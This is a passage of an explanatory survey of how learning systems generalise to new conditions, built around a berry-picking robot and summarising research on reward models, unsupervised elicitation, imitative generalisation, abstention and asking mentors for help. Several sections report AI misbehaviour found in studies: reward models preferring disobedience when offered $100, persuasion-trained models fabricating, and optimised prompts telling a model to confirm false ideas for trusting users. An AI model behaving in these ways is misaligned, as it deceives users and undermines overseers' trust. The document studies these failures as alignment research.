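Their rule depends on the assumption that an informative feature that is stable across the training domains will remain stable elsewhere. They checked this on one collection by measuring about two million features from thousands of networks. Some features that carried little information were nearly constant across the training domains but varied greatly when the hidden domain was included. The more informative features that were nearly constant in training remained so. This supports the assumption for that collection, but the researchers could check it only because they also had labelled pictures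 from the hidden domain. The berry robot cannot even apply the rule with data from the first valley alone, because measuring how a feature varies across domains requires at least two of them.

### Learning which algorithm suits which data

Even if no algorithm is best everywhere, a program might learn which one suits a given dataset. Jiang and Teney built such a program, OOD-Chameleon (OOD means "out-of-distribution"). It chooses among five algorithms: plain training, repeating examples from rare groups, discarding examples from common groups, concentrating on the groups with the highest errors, and requiring the network to separate rare groups by a wider margin.

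A group is a combination of a label and one other attribute, such as "cat, indoors". Jiang and Teney judge each algorithm by its worst-group error, which is its error rate on whichever group it handles worst. They trained the program in four steps:

1. They took large annotated collections and drew many smaller datasets from them, controlling how uneven the labels and attributes were and how closely the two were correlated.
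2. They trained a network on each dataset with each of the five algorithms, and counted an algorithm as suitable if its worst-group error was within five percentage points of the best.
3. They described each dataset by six numbers. Three gave the degrees of imbalance and correlation, and the others gave the number of examples, the number of input dimensions and how easily a network could pick up the misleading attribute.
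4. They trained a small neural network to predict from these six numbers which algorithms were suitable.

For a new dataset, the program calculates the six numbers and recommends an algorithm before anyone trains a network on the data. Jiang and Teney trained one version on datasets drawn from a collection of celebrity photographs, then tested it on other datasets from that collection and on 129 datasets of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives the average worst-group error, in per cent, for one of the two image networks they used.

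| Choice of algorithm | Celebrity photographs | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training every time | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| Algorithm with the best overall record on the training datasets | 51.3 | 42.4 |
| Discarding common examples every time | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| OOD-Chameleon's choice | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| Best algorithm for each dataset | 44.9 | 36.4 |

The program did better than always using the algorithm with the best overall record, even on kinds of pictures it had not trained on. It picked a suitable algorithm for 75.0% of the celebrity datasets and 80.6% of the cat and dog datasets. These figures are only 2.1 and 1.1 points higher than for always discarding common examples, but a designer would not know beforehand that this was the best fixed choice. Replacing the neural network with a decision tree, which people can read, reduced accuracy only slightly. The tree recommended plain training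 or repeating rare examples for mild shifts, and discarding common examples for severe shifts in datasets that were not too small.

Plain training came last among the five fixed choices here, though it had matched the specialised algorithms in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study. The two results are compatible because Jiang and Teney built their datasets around particular imbalances, gave the algorithms labels for the attribute that might mislead them, and scored each method only on the group where it performed worst.

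Jiang and Teney write that their program can be expected to work only for shifts related to those in its training set and within their range, and that nothing guarantees its advice outside that range. They made their datasets by resampling and leave tests on real-world shifts to future work. The link is therefore similar to the one for leaving out a domain, except that it applies to whole shifts, so the next shift must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

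Another limit appears in the first valley, where two of the four combinations of edibility and slope are missing, so an algorithm that repeats rare examples has no examples of them to repeat. The designer must also tell the program that slope is the attribute to distrust. If the designer named colour instead, at least five of the six numbers would be the same, because colour and slope match on every berry.

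### Tests by analogy for judgements people cannot check

Sometimes a learning machine will be used on cases that are too difficult for people to judge. For example, developers train language models, which produce text, partly by using reward models, which score that text. If a reward model learns from answers that people can grade, its developers want to know whether it will also correctly score answers that people cannot grade.

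Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed testing this on loosely similar changes that people can check. They built 69 pairs of datasets, each with one for training and one for testing, and used models that are now old. The reward model had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. In some pairs the two datasets were very different, such as programming and American history, or easy and hard mathematics. Other pairs separated following instructions from something that usually goes with it, such as sounding like a helpful person.

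The results looked excellent on the first sort of pair, where a reward model trained only on programming chose the better response to history questions 84% of the time. In one set of examples of the second sort, the prompt gave an instruction and mentioned that disobeying it would earn $100, and the reward model often preferred the response that disobeyed. It also preferred responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

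Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour personas like those in internet text rather than to judge whether a response followed the instruction. They tested this by comparing the reward model with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable under the original language model. The reward model made the same choice as this rule on 70% of test examples, but chose the correct response on only 66%. They found only weak evidence that it had learned to use predictability as a cue during training, so the cause remains unclear.

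They kept 15 of the 69 pairs as a benchmark, choosing varied ones on which ordinary training generalised poorly, and compared ways of adapting a model to a task. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, a widely used fine-tuning method averaged 94% accuracy, and a technique that reads the model's internal activity averaged 86%. When they came from different datasets, the technique that reads internal activity did better. It gained 12% over the predictability rule and fine-tuning gained 4%, on a scale where 48% would match a model trained directly on the new kind of case. Accuracy on familiar data therefore ranked these two methods in the wrong order, although among the techniques that read internal activity, those that were more accurate on familiar data also generalised better.

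They also used small models as substitutes for larger ones. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracies of a model with 13 billion adjustable weights correlated at 0.95 with those of a model with about 30 billion. For a model with 3 billion, the correlation was 0.74. This suggests that developers can test techniques on smaller models, which takes less computation, provided that larger models generalise in the same way. The researchers warn that their models differed in size by no more than about a factor of ten.

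If the reward model prefers disobedience for $100 even once, it does not always judge by instructions. Good results on all 69 pairs would not prove that it does, because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a model could pass every test by imitating human judgements. A technique that works on these tests might therefore fail where people have no sound judgement to imitate.

### Letting a model supply its own labels

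Another approach does without human answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues assume that a language model has already learned concepts such as truth from reading, so that developers only need to draw them out. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high value of

α × P − I.

P is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, and I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum "true". α sets the balance between them. P alone is not enough, because labels that are all the same are very easy to predict.

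The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it does not get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

The tests of the method used tasks with known answers. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, models trained on their own labels reached 77.0% accuracy, and models trained on correct labels reached 78.1%. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained on their own labels reached 68.0%, and models trained on paid workers' labels reached 65.5%.

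One of the tests, picking which of two blog posts a man had written, was closer to the intended use because people do badly at it. People were right about 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own labels was right 79.7% of the time and one trained on correct labels 80.5%. Here the method drew out an ability that training on human labels would not have. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

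For the method to work, the concept people want must stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues show this with an intentionally impossible task, in which the "better" poem of each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing led the model to group poems that way, and the method did no better than guessing. An unwanted concept may also produce coherent labels. In the first valley, for example, "south-slope berries are edible" is as coherent as "red berries are edible".

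Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests have been too easy. They tried a range of methods that use no labels, or only labels from an easier task, on data with three difficulties that real applications may have.

The first difficulty is that a feature can stand out more than truth does. When the researchers added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than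 their factual correctness.

The second difficulty is a lopsided training set. The researchers asked methods to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method, which had learned from the easy labelled task of comparing the sizes of numbers, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. But some methods judged mathematics about as well as usual after training only on wrong solutions.

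The third difficulty is a question without a definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions and hoped the methods would be much less confident about the opinions. Several methods were accurate on the mathematics problems, but all were nearly as confident about the opinions.

The "two hopes" are to combine many predictors and to train on unlabelled hard cases together with labelled easy ones. Some combinations of predictors followed factual accuracy rather than political leaning, and no other method did. But neither idea worked reliably across the three difficulties.

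These results show that high scores on standard tasks are weak evidence of how a method will perform on tasks with these difficulties. They do not show that Wen and colleagues' full method would fail in the same way, because Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that retrains the model. They used a prompting method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found to give labels of similar accuracy. They also warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people would use such methods precisely where they have no correct labels to compare with. Even a method that passes on their own datasets, they add, may still meet a difficulty that nobody thought to include.

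### What a finite number of tests can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove results about what black-box testing alone can establish about a system. In a black-box test, an evaluator chooses inputs and sees how well the system does on them, but cannot look inside it.

Suppose first that the evaluator wants to know a system's average error in each of m environments. If the environments have no cases in common, the evaluator in effect has to test each one separately. If they overlap, a single set of tests can serve them all. The evaluator draws cases from some common distribution q and reweights the results for each environment, in the same way as the robot's designer reweighted berries by slope. The number of tests needed is then at most a constant times

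(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

Here ε is the largest error the evaluator will accept in any estimate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. V measures the misfit between the best q and the environment it suits least. For an environment with probabilities p(z), the misfit is the sum of p(z)²/q(z) over all cases z, minus one.

Suppose red south-slope berries and blue north-slope berries each make up half of the first valley, and the second valley has all four combinations in equal numbers. The best q gives 3/8 to each of the two kinds that both valleys contain and 1/8 to each of the other two. Then 1 + V is 4/3, only a third more than its value for two identical valleys, so testing for both valleys at once adds little to the testing needed. But if nobody can test a red berry from a north slope, overlap fails for that kind and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator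 knows every environment in advance.

The second result concerns claims that a system is right about every case, such as every addition problem. If the system could be any program of a certain size, it may make all its mistakes on inputs that the evaluator never tries. Suppose each input has 40 yes-or-no features, so that there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and the system is wrong on 1,000 of them. A million random tests have less than one chance in a thousand of finding a mistake. Wu and colleagues prove that no black-box procedure, however clever, avoids this problem in general, even if the number of tests exceeds the length of the system's description.

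Those 1,000 mistakes hardly matter to a user whose inputs are random, but they do matter if the inputs are concentrated among them, as might happen after a shift in the data or if an opponent chooses the inputs.

Knowing how the system works can remove the difficulty. In the 19-number example, two correct answers are enough to prove that a program computes f(x) = x if the evaluator already knows that it computes some straight line, but even eighteen are not enough if it could compute any function. The proof depends on knowing that the program computes a line, which the tests did not show.

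### Moving the untested step

Every substitute test leaves a step from the test to the cases of use. Suppose that a designer gives a method an even chance of working in the second valley and then tests it in a third. With probability p the two valleys are alike in whatever matters, so the method passes in one exactly if it works in the other. Otherwise the result is unrelated to the second valley, and a pass is as likely as a failure. After a pass, the probability that the method works in the second valley is

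(1 + p) / 2.

This is 60% if p is 0.2 and 95% if p is 0.9. Further tests in the third valley would make the designer more certain about that valley, but they would not change p.

The designer could try to test this link, say by checking whether methods that passed in the third valley later worked in a fourth. This would show how well the third valley predicts the fourth, but the designer would still have to assume that it predicts the second about as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly conclude that, in their own field, both plain training and its rivals rest on assumptions that nobody can test in advance, and that "only time can tell" whether a choice was good.

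But some of these steps are much smaller than others. Going straight from the first valley to the second requires a guess about a kind of berry that nobody has tried. If the third valley contains red berries on north slopes, its results rule out many of the worlds that the two-worlds proof relies on. The designer then needs to assume only that berries of the same kind are alike in the second and third valleys.

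Clymer and colleagues compare their datasets to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers in which engineers test aircraft parts. Engineers understand enough physics to know which flight conditions a tunnel reproduces. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a reward model generalises from easy questions to hard ones, so drawing conclusions about untestable cases from the datasets takes a larger leap. In the berry example, a botanist who knows what makes the berries poisonous could tell the designer which differences between the valleys matter, and so which valley would make the best test.

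## What a designer can do when no test is available

Suppose the robot starts work in the second valley tomorrow, and the designer has no other valley to test it in. The colour rule and the slope rule both fit every berry the robot has seen. The designer could choose the rule that seems more plausible. Alternatively, the robot could keep both rules and, when they disagree about a berry, either leave it alone or ask somebody.

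### Letting people make the untested step

When developers train a neural network on old cases and run it on new ones, the details of the training affect how it generalises. In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says this approach relies on a "somewhat strange prior", which he thinks is far from what a person would believe after studying the same data. He proposes using the way people generalise instead.

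If there are few enough cases, a designer could have someone study the old ones and predict the new ones. If there are too many new cases, the person could predict a random sample of them, and a network could learn to imitate those predictions. When there is also too much old data for anyone to study, Christiano proposes searching for written guidance, z, that captures what a person would have learned from the data.

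Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version of this method, based on work with Christiano. In her example, the old data are labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky is on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. People would find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" much more plausible than this rule, even if they had never heard of huskies.

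The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various texts z are. Then, taking a text as true, they judge how probable each label is for some of the old cases. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search uses these networks to find the text with the highest score. People keep supplying new judgements as the search reaches new kinds of text.
3. People read the winning text and use it to label a random sample of the new cases.
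4. A network learns to imitate those labels, and then labels the rest of the new cases.

The score is

log Prior(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z) over all old cases x with known outcomes y.

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to outcome y if they assume the text is true. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the text with the highest total is the one that Bayes' rule would make most probable for a person who could study all the data.

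Suppose that people given either "red berries are edible" or "south-slope berries are edible" assign a probability of 99% to the true outcome for each of 1,000 berries from the first valley. For both texts, the log probabilities then sum to 1,000 × ln 0.99, or about −10.1, so only the prior distinguishes them. If people find the colour text 20 times as plausible, its total score is higher by ln 20, or about 3.0.

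A small difference in fit can outweigh that preference. If colours are slightly harder to judge than slopes, people using the colour text might give the true outcomes a probability of only 98%. The colour text's sum would fall to −20.2, and the slope text would win even if people found the colour text 25,000 times as plausible. People's judgement therefore decides between the rival texts only when they fit the old data almost equally well.

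In step 4, the network only has to interpolate, because the cases that people labelled are a random sample of those it will label. The designer needs to see berries from the second valley to draw this sample, but nobody has to taste them. Christiano accepts that random sampling limits only the average error. Suppose that people label N cases, that the network will label 10N more, and that it gives a disastrous answer to one case in 10N on average. The labelled sample has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, but the network has about a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer among the 10N cases it labels.

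### Objections to relying on people's judgement

The guidance may be too long for anyone to judge. Christiano first imagined z as a few pages, then as a library, and later wrote that he expected it to be about as large as the network it competes with. Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey everything a network has learned about images or protein folding. She suggests that z could instead be a network with written notes about what its parts detect. But a note that called a snow detector a husky detector would fit the old photographs just as well, so people would have to spot the mistake from the network's structure.

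Even a text of simple statements can be hard to evaluate as a whole. If it contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 23,000. Real statements also depend on each other. For example, a text might state that the soil is acid, that the bushes are wild and that the red berries are poisonous. Suppose that each statement has a ½ chance of being true, and that any two have a ¼ chance of both being true. If the berries are poisonous only when exactly one of the other statements is true, all three statements cannot be true together. If the berries are poisonous only when both or neither of the others are true, the chance that all three are true is ¼. Someone who can consider only two statements at a time cannot tell these two cases apart.

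Christiano and Barnes hope other AI systems could help by breaking a large question into smaller ones or debating it in front of a person. This might make long guidance manageable, but the designer would need a reason to trust those systems on the new cases.

People's priors may also be wrong. It is still reasonable to consult well-informed people, because the designer arguably has nothing better to use than their judgement, and they can adopt a network's prior if they think it is better than their own. But the two-worlds proof applies to the whole procedure, including the people, because people who see the same old data and the same new berries will choose the same guidance and give the same labels in both worlds.

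The search may also find guidance that is persuasive but false, because it looks for texts that people will rate as plausible and may examine a very large number of them. If one false text in 1,000 seems more plausible than the true one and fits the data equally well, a search through 10,000 false texts will find about ten such texts. In related work on language models, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models only to change people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Rewards that also depended on how the model persuaded people helped to reduce this behaviour.

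Leaving plausibility out of the score would not help. Researchers sometimes search for a prompt (the text given to a language model) that will make the model produce a particular answer. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) report that searches based on fit alone consistently produce unintelligible strings. They obtained effective, readable prompts by treating the search as Bayesian inference over prompts. A prior can therefore keep a search among texts that people understand, though a readable text can still be false.

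People may also disagree about how to apply the guidance. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 written rules for an AI system on 5,000 real-world scenarios, using five language models as judges. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half the scenarios. Human readers might agree more often, but they could still disagree about borderline cases of "wolf-like" or "red".

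Biddulph and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Barnes's proposal, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They raised a language model's reward by searching for new instructions instead of adjusting its weights. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the false ideas of trusting users. The search produced instructions that told the model to debunk such ideas for sceptical users and confirm them for trusting ones. Anyone who reads those instructions can see the problem and delete the offending part.

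Deleting such parts generally reduced the bad behaviour, though leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged it. In two of the three settings, no written instructions earned as much reward as adjusting the weights. These results support the idea that people can inspect a learned rule written in words, and also the worry that some useful knowledge is hard to put into words. They do not test whether people's priors lead to good predictions on new kinds of case. A reader who noticed the resemblance to imitative generalisation knew of no empirical work on that method, which Barnes calls "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

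### Acting only where the remaining rules agree

A designer who does not want to choose between the rules can have the robot keep both. Computer scientists call the set of rules that fit all the data the version space. The robot acts only when every rule in the set gives the same answer.

| Berry | Colour rule | Slope rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, south slope | edible | edible | serves it |
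| Red, north slope | edible | inedible | abstains |
| Not red, south slope | inedible | edible | abstains |
| Not red, north slope | inedible | inedible | throws it away |

If one of the two rules is correct in the second valley, the robot never makes a mistake when it acts, even if it does not know which rule is correct and the berries are not i.i.d. This is consistent with the two-worlds proof, because that proof concerns learners that have to predict every case. But the robot leaves half of the berries alone if the four kinds are equally common.

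The robot can eventually stop abstaining if somebody tells it the outcome each time. Suppose it starts with N rules, one of which is correct. Whenever it abstains, at least two rules disagree, so the outcome shows that at least one of them is wrong. It can therefore abstain at most N − 1 times, because by then only the correct rule is left. If nobody tells it the outcomes, it can't eliminate any rules and will keep abstaining on the same kinds of berry forever.

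Abstentions can also become rare without such feedback if new berries come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a berry is edible if its redness is above some unknown level, and the robot has seen n berries with their outcomes. The robot treats every level between the reddest inedible berry and the palest edible one as possible, and abstains on a new berry only if its redness falls in that gap. This happens only if the new berry is closer to the true level than every old berry on the same side of it. At most two of the n + 1 berries can be the closest on their side, and under the i.i.d. assumption the new berry is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most 2/(n + 1), or 2% after 99 berries.

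The situation is very different when the new cases come from elsewhere and the robot keeps rules based on many features. Suppose that k features, such as colour, slope and leaf shape, all matched edibility perfectly in the first valley. In the second valley, each feature points to "edible" for half of the berries, independently of the others. If the robot keeps one rule for each feature, all of them agree on a share of the berries equal to

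2 × (1/2)^k = 1 / 2^(k−1).

That is 50% for two features, 25% for three, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten, so a very cautious robot could be almost useless.

How often a learner must abstain depends less on how many rules it keeps than on where those rules disagree. Adding "berries that are both red and from a south slope are edible" to the colour and slope rules would not make the robot abstain more, because the new rule agrees with the other two wherever they agree with each other. But in the 19-number example, a learner that keeps only f(x) = x and the cubic must abstain on all sixteen unseen inputs, the same as if it kept all 288 quintillion functions that fit the data.

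A learner that kept every possible rule could never predict anything about a case it had not seen. The designer therefore has to leave some rules out, and this choice introduces an inductive bias. If the correct rule is left out, agreement among the remaining rules may give false confidence. For example, the soil in the second valley might make red berries poisonous on both slopes. The colour and slope rules would still agree that red south-slope berries are safe, and the robot would serve them.

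Another way to abstain is to draw a tight boundary around the known cases and refuse to judge anything outside it. *Ambiguity Detection* proposes looking for the smallest and simplest region that contains the training data. It penalises complexity as well as size because the smallest region would contain only the training cases. A region's complexity depends on the language used to describe it, as with Solomonoff's mixture.

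A learner can also ask for help more often the more its models disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, want events to unfold much as they would have if a human demonstrator had been acting throughout. One cautious way to pursue this aim is to keep several models of the demonstrator, take each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. If the models disagree completely, the learner always asks. Suppose instead that one model gives "serve" 90% and "throw away" 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The learner then serves the berry with probability 60%, throws it away with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

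### Choosing which question to ask

In active learning, the learner chooses which cases people should label. The robot could choose between its two rules by asking about a single red berry from a north slope, if one of the rules is correct and somebody can reliably find out whether the berry is edible.

When there are many rules, a learner that chooses its questions well can need far fewer answers. If it can always find a case on which half of the remaining rules predict one outcome and half predict the other, each answer eliminates half of them. Ten answers are then enough to single out one rule among 1,000, whereas a learner that waits for disagreements to arise may need 999. Choosing the questions can still help when the rules can't be split so evenly.

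Many learners request labels for cases close to the boundary they have already learned. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old story to show why this can fail. A network was supposed to detect tanks in photographs, but all the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If it then requested labels for cases near its boundary, it might show people meaningless patterns of medium brightness. They would answer "no tank", and the network would only raise its brightness threshold.

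A more useful question would be about a tank on a cloudy day, but to ask it, the learner has to notice that the photographs also fit a different rule. Arbital suggests blocking the concept a learner has found, then retraining the learner to see whether it can find another. If the berry robot first learned the slope rule, the designer could hide the slopes and train it again. The robot would find the colour rule, and could then ask about a berry that the two rules classify differently. This procedure can find only alternatives that the robot can represent, so the designer's choice of features and rules still matters.

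### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Some tests can do lasting harm, such as tasting a berry to find out whether it is poisonous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner has two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner cannot find out which is which without trying one, and it cannot recover from a bad choice.

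Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because somebody periodically resets the learner. Some theories instead measure only how well the learner does from its present position. By that standard, a learner that has entered Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Other theories assume the learner starts with enough knowledge to avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in its place.

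Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They calculate its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying its chances for each round. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of staying safe throughout. To have a 99% chance, it must be about 99.999% safe in each round. A low average error is therefore not enough. They want the learner's total extra risk, compared with that of a mentor it can ask for help, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

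The learner also has to become self-sufficient, which means that the share of rounds in which it asks for help should approach zero. To make this possible, they assume that advice about one case is nearly as good for similar cases. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in case x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action in that case. The assumption is that for any two cases x and x′,

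|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

For example, if L is 0.2 and two berries are 0.05 apart, applying the mentor's advice about one berry to the other changes the chance of safety by at most one percentage point.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The learner can ask ever more rarely and still avoid catastrophe if it also knows a suitably limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class is limited enough if it could be learned in the standard setting, where mistakes are recoverable, even with an opponent choosing every case. A looser limit is enough if nobody can concentrate the cases on a few chosen points.

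The later paper extends the result to a learner that must also earn rewards. Its average loss compared with the mentor, called average regret, approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking, even if some errors are irreversible and it never meets exactly the same situation twice. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the bound on average regret, the learner needs 2^(2n+2) times as many rounds, which is 64 times as many for two dimensions and about 4.2 million for ten.

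Plaut and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy, who also studied learners with mentors. Kosoy's learner can eventually do better than its mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. To get this result, Kosoy assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations, but guarantee only that their learner will do about as well as the mentor.

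### How does the learner know when to ask?

A learner that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations needs a way to recognise them, and its behaviour depends heavily on how it measures similarity. In the berry example, suppose a mentor has told the robot to serve red south-slope berries and throw away blue north-slope ones, and the robot asks only if a new berry is more than 1 unit from every berry it has advice about. If a change of slope counts as 0.5 units and a change of colour as 3, a red north-slope berry is close to the red south-slope ones, so the robot serves it without asking. If we swap those numbers, the berry is close to the blue north-slope ones, so the robot throws it away without asking. It asks about this berry only if both changes count as more than 1 unit.

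The guarantees depend on the distances being suitable, so they cannot be used to choose among these measures. To choose one, a designer must decide which differences might matter, and the first valley provides no evidence about that.

Benjamin Plaut, the lead author of both papers, has set out a research agenda on detecting unfamiliar conditions and acting cautiously in them. One of its experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so the learner's experience did not show whether the goal was to reach the coin or the wall. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not reliably detect when the coin had moved. A simple rule of asking for help after a long time on an unsolved level worked better.

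That rule works because a learner in the game can fail for a while without doing harm. The berry robot may get no such warning before it serves a poisonous berry. The CoinRun result therefore supports asking for help in general, but also shows that a learner may not recognise the change that makes its goal ambiguous.

A mentor may also be unavailable or slow to reply. Plaut's agenda includes learners that fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain may cause an accident. In one experiment, language models that carry out tasks were given an added instruction to quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This suggests that some systems take risks they could have avoided with little loss of helpfulness.

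Even a mentor who always replies can help only as much as they know. Someone from the second valley who has eaten its berries for years can give the robot new evidence. But if the mentor has only seen the first valley, they are guessing from the same experience as the robot, so asking them is another way of using a human prior.

### What each response has to assume

| Response | Main assumption | Cost | Where the inductive bias enters |
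|---|---|---|---|
| Use guidance that people find plausible | People's judgement favours guidance that is right about the new cases | Many human judgements and a difficult search | People's priors and their reading of the guidance |
| Act only where the rules agree | The rules are right wherever they all agree | Every disputed case goes unanswered | The set of rules that the designer keeps |
| Seek evidence or ask a mentor | The answers are right, and the learner knows when to ask | Labels, delays and the mentor's time | The rules it compares and its measure of similarity |

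If the robot can wait for an answer, the best of these options is to ask somebody who knows the second valley, because the answer adds information that the first valley did not contain. If nobody knows, and leaving a berry alone does little harm, the robot can abstain instead of risking a guess. People's guidance is most useful when the robot has to deal with every berry, because it must then guess, and people may have good reasons for preferring one guess.

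A designer can combine all three. People could list the rules they find plausible, and the robot could act where those rules agree and ask a mentor about the other berries. If the list contains only the colour and slope rules and one of them is correct, a single reliable answer about a red north-slope berry is enough to tell which.

But suppose somebody adds a rule like Goodman's "grue", such as "red berries are edible until midnight and inedible afterwards". At midnight the robot will stop serving red berries and ask the mentor again. If the list contains a similar rule for every later night, it will have to ask again each night. To prevent this, the designer must remove those rules before there is any evidence against them.
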